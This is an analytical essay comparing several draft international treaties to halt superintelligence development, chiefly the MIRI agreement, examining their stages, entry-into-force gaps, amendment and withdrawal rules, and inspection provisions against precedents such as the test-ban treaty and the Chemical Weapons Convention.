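In an appendix, Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their agreement, a path they call a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They expect each stage to reinforce the next, but they don't set conditions for moving between stages. The last column of the table therefore lists conditions that might be needed.

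| MIRI's stage | What would happen | What could lead to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laying the foundation | The American and Chinese leaders declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries start tracking chips. | A serious incident that makes both governments want a direct channel |
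| 2. Better communication | Officials set up secure channels. Each year the two governments confidentially disclose their most important AI systems and data centres, and they warn each other of major training runs. | Disclosures that match what each side's intelligence agencies see; a negotiating mandate |
| 3. Commitments and verification | The two countries lead negotiations on the training ban, chip controls and research limits, and test ways to monitor chips. | A successful monitoring trial; signature; approval in Washington and Beijing; deposit of ratifications |
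| 4. Institutions | States carry out the agreement. | Inspections that both powers trust; money for safety research |
| 5. Solving the problem | Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. | Convincing evidence of safety, and a decision to lift the limits |
| 6. Safe superintelligence | The world applies the solutions and keeps its safeguards. | None; this is the last stage |

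In the terms used for other treaties, MIRI's first three stages are exploratory talks, interim measures and negotiation. The last three are phases, because the agreement already applies and states' tasks under it change from one to the next. The appendix does not cover signature, ratification or entry into force, which would have to come between the third stage and the fourth. The nuclear test ban treaty has been stuck between signature and entry into force for thirty years.

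Events have not followed MIRI's order either. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which belongs to the second stage, although they had not made the joint declaration on cyberattacks that belongs to the first. The order doesn't matter much for these early measures, since a hotline is useful without a declaration, but it matters more later. If the two countries negotiated a training ban before testing any way to monitor chips, they would have to guess which inspections would work.

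MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement, suggests that governments might act if there is an alarming crisis or near miss, if public support for regulation surges, or if policymakers come to understand the danger better. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want to require companies to report incidents, which would bring evidence of harm to the public.

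The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small test of this idea. It probably helped to bring about the American and Chinese announcement about ten weeks later, but that announcement covered only a channel and a dialogue. Alarm can make leaders want an agreement, but they would still need someone to convene the talks, a text that both governments could accept and enough votes in the Senate.

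Other states would have more practical reasons to join. Under Article I of the MIRI agreement, countries outside it could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. MIRI also proposes offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and accepts that sanctions may be necessary against holdouts. This pressure could work well once the two powers had joined, since American companies design most AI chips, but it would not help bring those two powers in.

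The step from the fifth stage to the sixth would be the most consequential, but the appendix does not specify who would decide to take it. The suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a field of safety research with years of success behind it and a consensus that its methods work. Under the agreement's amendment rule, the decision would presumably fall to the council, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely. Finke's criticism that treaties lack criteria for ending applies here too.

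### The texts compared

The next table compares the four texts with the clauses and preparations that earlier treaties needed. "Specified" means the text has a working provision. "Mentioned" means the text refers to the matter without settling it, or refers to it only in notes and appendices. Scholefield and colleagues list provisions without numbering them as articles.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Scholefield and colleagues |
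|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for negotiations | Mentioned: the United States and China lead talks (Appendix C) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Negotiating mandate | Mentioned: subjects only (Appendix C) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rule for adopting the text | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Signature and ratification | Absent | Absent | Specified (Art. XIII) | Absent |
| Entry-into-force threshold | Absent | Absent | Specified: two ratifications, then 60 days (Art. XIII) | Mentioned: the United States and China must be parties |
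| Interim measures | Mentioned (Appendices B, C and D) | Absent; a note advises against smaller first steps | Absent | Mentioned: incident reports, audits and checks on cloud customers |
| Preparatory body | Absent | Absent | Absent; parties negotiate an agency later (Art. VI) | Absent; relies on existing institutes |
| Phased duties | Mentioned: 120 days to consolidate chips (Art. V); six stages (Appendix C) | Mentioned: 120 days to consolidate chips (Art. V) | Mentioned: ceiling to fall over time (Art. III) | Absent |
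| Decisions once in force | Specified: council consensus (Art. III) | Specified: mostly council majority (Art. III) | Absent | Mentioned: institutes set the threshold |
| Amendment | Specified: council consensus (Art. XIV) | Specified: all parties accept, or none objects within 90 days (Art. XIV) | Absent for the text; yearly review of the ceiling (Arts. III and X) | Mentioned: institutes revise the threshold |
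| Withdrawal | Specified: 12 months' notice (Art. XV) | Specified: 12 months' notice (Art. XV) | Specified: 6 months' notice (Art. XIII) | Absent |

The gaps are mostly in the upper rows, which cover the period before a treaty takes effect. A researcher can reasonably leave the forum and the mandate out of a draft and discuss them elsewhere, because treaties rarely record which forum should negotiate them. The negotiations are over by the time anyone signs. Omitting signature, ratification and entry into force is harder to excuse, because provisions on these normally belong in the treaty itself.

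Miotti includes all three, along with accession and a depositary, in one article of six short paragraphs. But his treaty has no voting rule for changing the ceiling, which is meant to fall as algorithms improve. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Article VI would let a future agency adjust it, but the parties would only have to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. The nuclear powers have had a similar duty to negotiate disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. Until the agency existed, every change to the ceiling would probably have to follow the ordinary rules for amending treaties, and a party that refused a change could keep the old limit.

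The MIRI agreement's missing threshold for entry into force affects several other articles. For example, each party has 120 days from entry into force to find its larger clusters of chips, list them and move them into monitored facilities, but without a threshold, nobody can say when that period would start.

The same date determines which models count as existing, because Article II applies the rules for existing models to any training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force". A company could therefore train a model far above the ceiling while governments were still ratifying, and then keep selling it. Using the date of adoption instead would remove most of the incentive to do this.

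The lack of a preparatory body would cause problems as soon as the agreement entered into force. Article V requires the agreement's technical body to approve any transfer of AI chips before it goes ahead. Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the site and give written approval before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Article VI stops production at any AI chip factory where monitoring is not yet in place. If the technical body had no staff by then, the parties would have to stop making and moving AI chips or break the agreement immediately.

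Scher and colleagues recommend that, before the agreement takes effect, governments start tracking chips, pay for trial inspections and use their intelligence agencies to estimate where other countries' data centres are. Each government could do this by itself, but nobody would be hiring the technical body's inspectors or agreeing on their procedures. The chemical-weapons commission did that work in the four years before its treaty took effect.

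The paper also considers a phased start. Parties might declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones after that. Inspectors would begin with the sites that are hardest to hide. The paper acknowledges that this would give a government more time to conceal its smaller data centres.

The MIRI agreement includes a proposal for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not ratify a treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would let inspectors into the most important chip factories without forcing Beijing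 to accept Taiwan as a party, though China would still have to tolerate the arrangement.

### Amendment by two governments

Under Article XIV of the MIRI agreement, an amendment takes effect when the executive council agrees to it by consensus. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI accepts that the council may never have more. The council must send each proposed amendment to all the parties with an explanation. The other parties can recommend amendments but can't vote on them, and the council doesn't have to adopt them.

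Article XIV departs from the usual rule that an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. By joining, a country consents in advance to any amendment on which the United States and China agree. For example, if Japan joined and the council later extended the agreement's ban on research to robotics, Japan would be bound by the change without having to ratify it.

The clause is probably lawful, but Japan's parliament might well refuse to approve it, because a single vote would approve every future change that two other governments might make. The clause would cause similar trouble in the United States, where the president's representative on the council could agree to an important amendment without a Senate vote. Senators would probably consent only on the condition that they vote on each amendment, which would slow down a procedure meant to be quick.

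Under Article XV, a party that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its larger clusters of AI chips. Article XII would still allow other states to take "Protective Actions" against it, including military strikes as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. These rules are meant to prevent a country from leaving with its chips and starting a race, but they also mean that Japan could not escape an amendment without giving up most of its AI industry.

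Some treaties already bind states to changes they voted against, though these precedents are more limited. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule applied only to chemicals already in the treaty, and all the parties could vote. An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member once two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The great powers have a veto there too, but they cannot amend the Charter by themselves.

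Scher and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that AI changes quickly and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to approve. They also argue that the council reflects where power over AI lies. They write in their commentary on Article XIV that revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires the support of only two.

The book version had the opposite problem, because every party had to accept an amendment, or at least not reject it within 90 days of the council recommending it. If a hundred states joined and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a given amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 37%. The 90-day rule helped with slow or indifferent governments, but any one government could still block the amendment by rejecting it.

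The book's draft treaty made technical changes much easier. A majority of the council members present could revise the training ceiling, so six votes would be enough at the minimum attendance of ten. Neither the United States nor China had a veto, so a group of countries with few AI companies could have lowered the ceiling for both. Neither government would likely accept that, which may be why the later agreement gave each of them a veto over everything.

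In the book version, a majority of the council can order a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The MIRI agreement requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the agreement, the two powers would also rely on their own intelligence agencies, but a spy satellite cannot show what a chip is computing.

Negotiators could combine the two approaches by using one procedure to change numerical limits and another to add duties. The United States, China and two-thirds of the other parties might be able to adjust the training ceiling or the size of cluster that needs monitoring for every party. Scher and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. A new duty, such as a wider ban on research, would bind only the states that ratified it. Some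 states would then stay outside the new ban, and researchers could move there. That risk is real, but fewer states might join the treaty if two governments could rewrite their obligations.

### Are detailed drafts premature?

Scher and colleagues offer their agreement as an end goal and don't claim that governments are ready for it. They expect the states involved to negotiate their own version, probably as several separate agreements. Their main defence is that leaders who suddenly decided to act would need measures they could adopt quickly. MIRI adds that people are often right that the political will for a policy is missing, "right up until it suddenly isn't". On this view, the end goal has to be clear in advance, but the procedure for reaching it can wait until governments want a treaty.

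MIRI's position has changed. A note to the book version advises governments against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The later agreement includes the six stages and says that a gradual approach is closer to how states have reached arms control agreements in the past, but it does not recommend that particular path.

Scholefield and colleagues summarise several earlier criticisms that treaty proposals neglect the process of reaching a treaty. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that states can agree on a treaty soon, given the rivalry between them and the "painstaking process" of negotiation and ratification. They expect non-binding agreements and declarations to come first, which could help states reach stronger agreements later. Huw Roberts and others would also build on existing institutions, perhaps with an expert body that identifies common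 goals.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas come closest to the criticism made here. They favour a framework convention but recognise that it could be too broad to achieve much. They therefore recommend that the convention list its likely protocols from the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one, and set up an institution to check compliance. This would fill part of the gap between a first agreement and binding limits. As Scholefield and colleagues describe them, these writers are concerned mainly with the order of agreements, and less with what must happen between signing a treaty and being bound by it.

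History gives MIRI some support. The IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents helped governments act quickly after Chernobyl, and Austria's draft helped the landmine negotiators. In both cases, though, governments or their own agency had prepared the text, and a forum was ready to use it.

The failure of the Baruch Plan casts doubt on the idea that procedure follows political will. The plan had a clear goal, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should take the first risk. Better provisions on uranium mines would not have settled that dispute. Similarly, improving a treaty's text on training limits may not settle which AI power should disclose its chips first.

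The clearest counterexample is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which had overwhelming support in 1996 but has never taken effect because of its entry-into-force clause. In Latin America, by contrast, allowing states to waive the entry-into-force conditions made the Treaty of Tlatelolco possible. In both cases, the rule on entry into force affected the outcome at least as much as the ban itself did.

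There is still a case for leaving the threshold blank, because researchers cannot know which governments would insist on whose ratification, and a placeholder can be hard to remove, as the test-ban chairman found. That danger is much smaller for an unofficial draft, which no government has endorsed. A draft could also include two or three versions of the clause side by side, with an explanation of what each would do. One might require ratification by the United States, China and ten other states. Another might add a vote to go ahead if either power had not ratified after three years. Governments would then start with a choice and be less likely to settle the clause in a hurry at the end.
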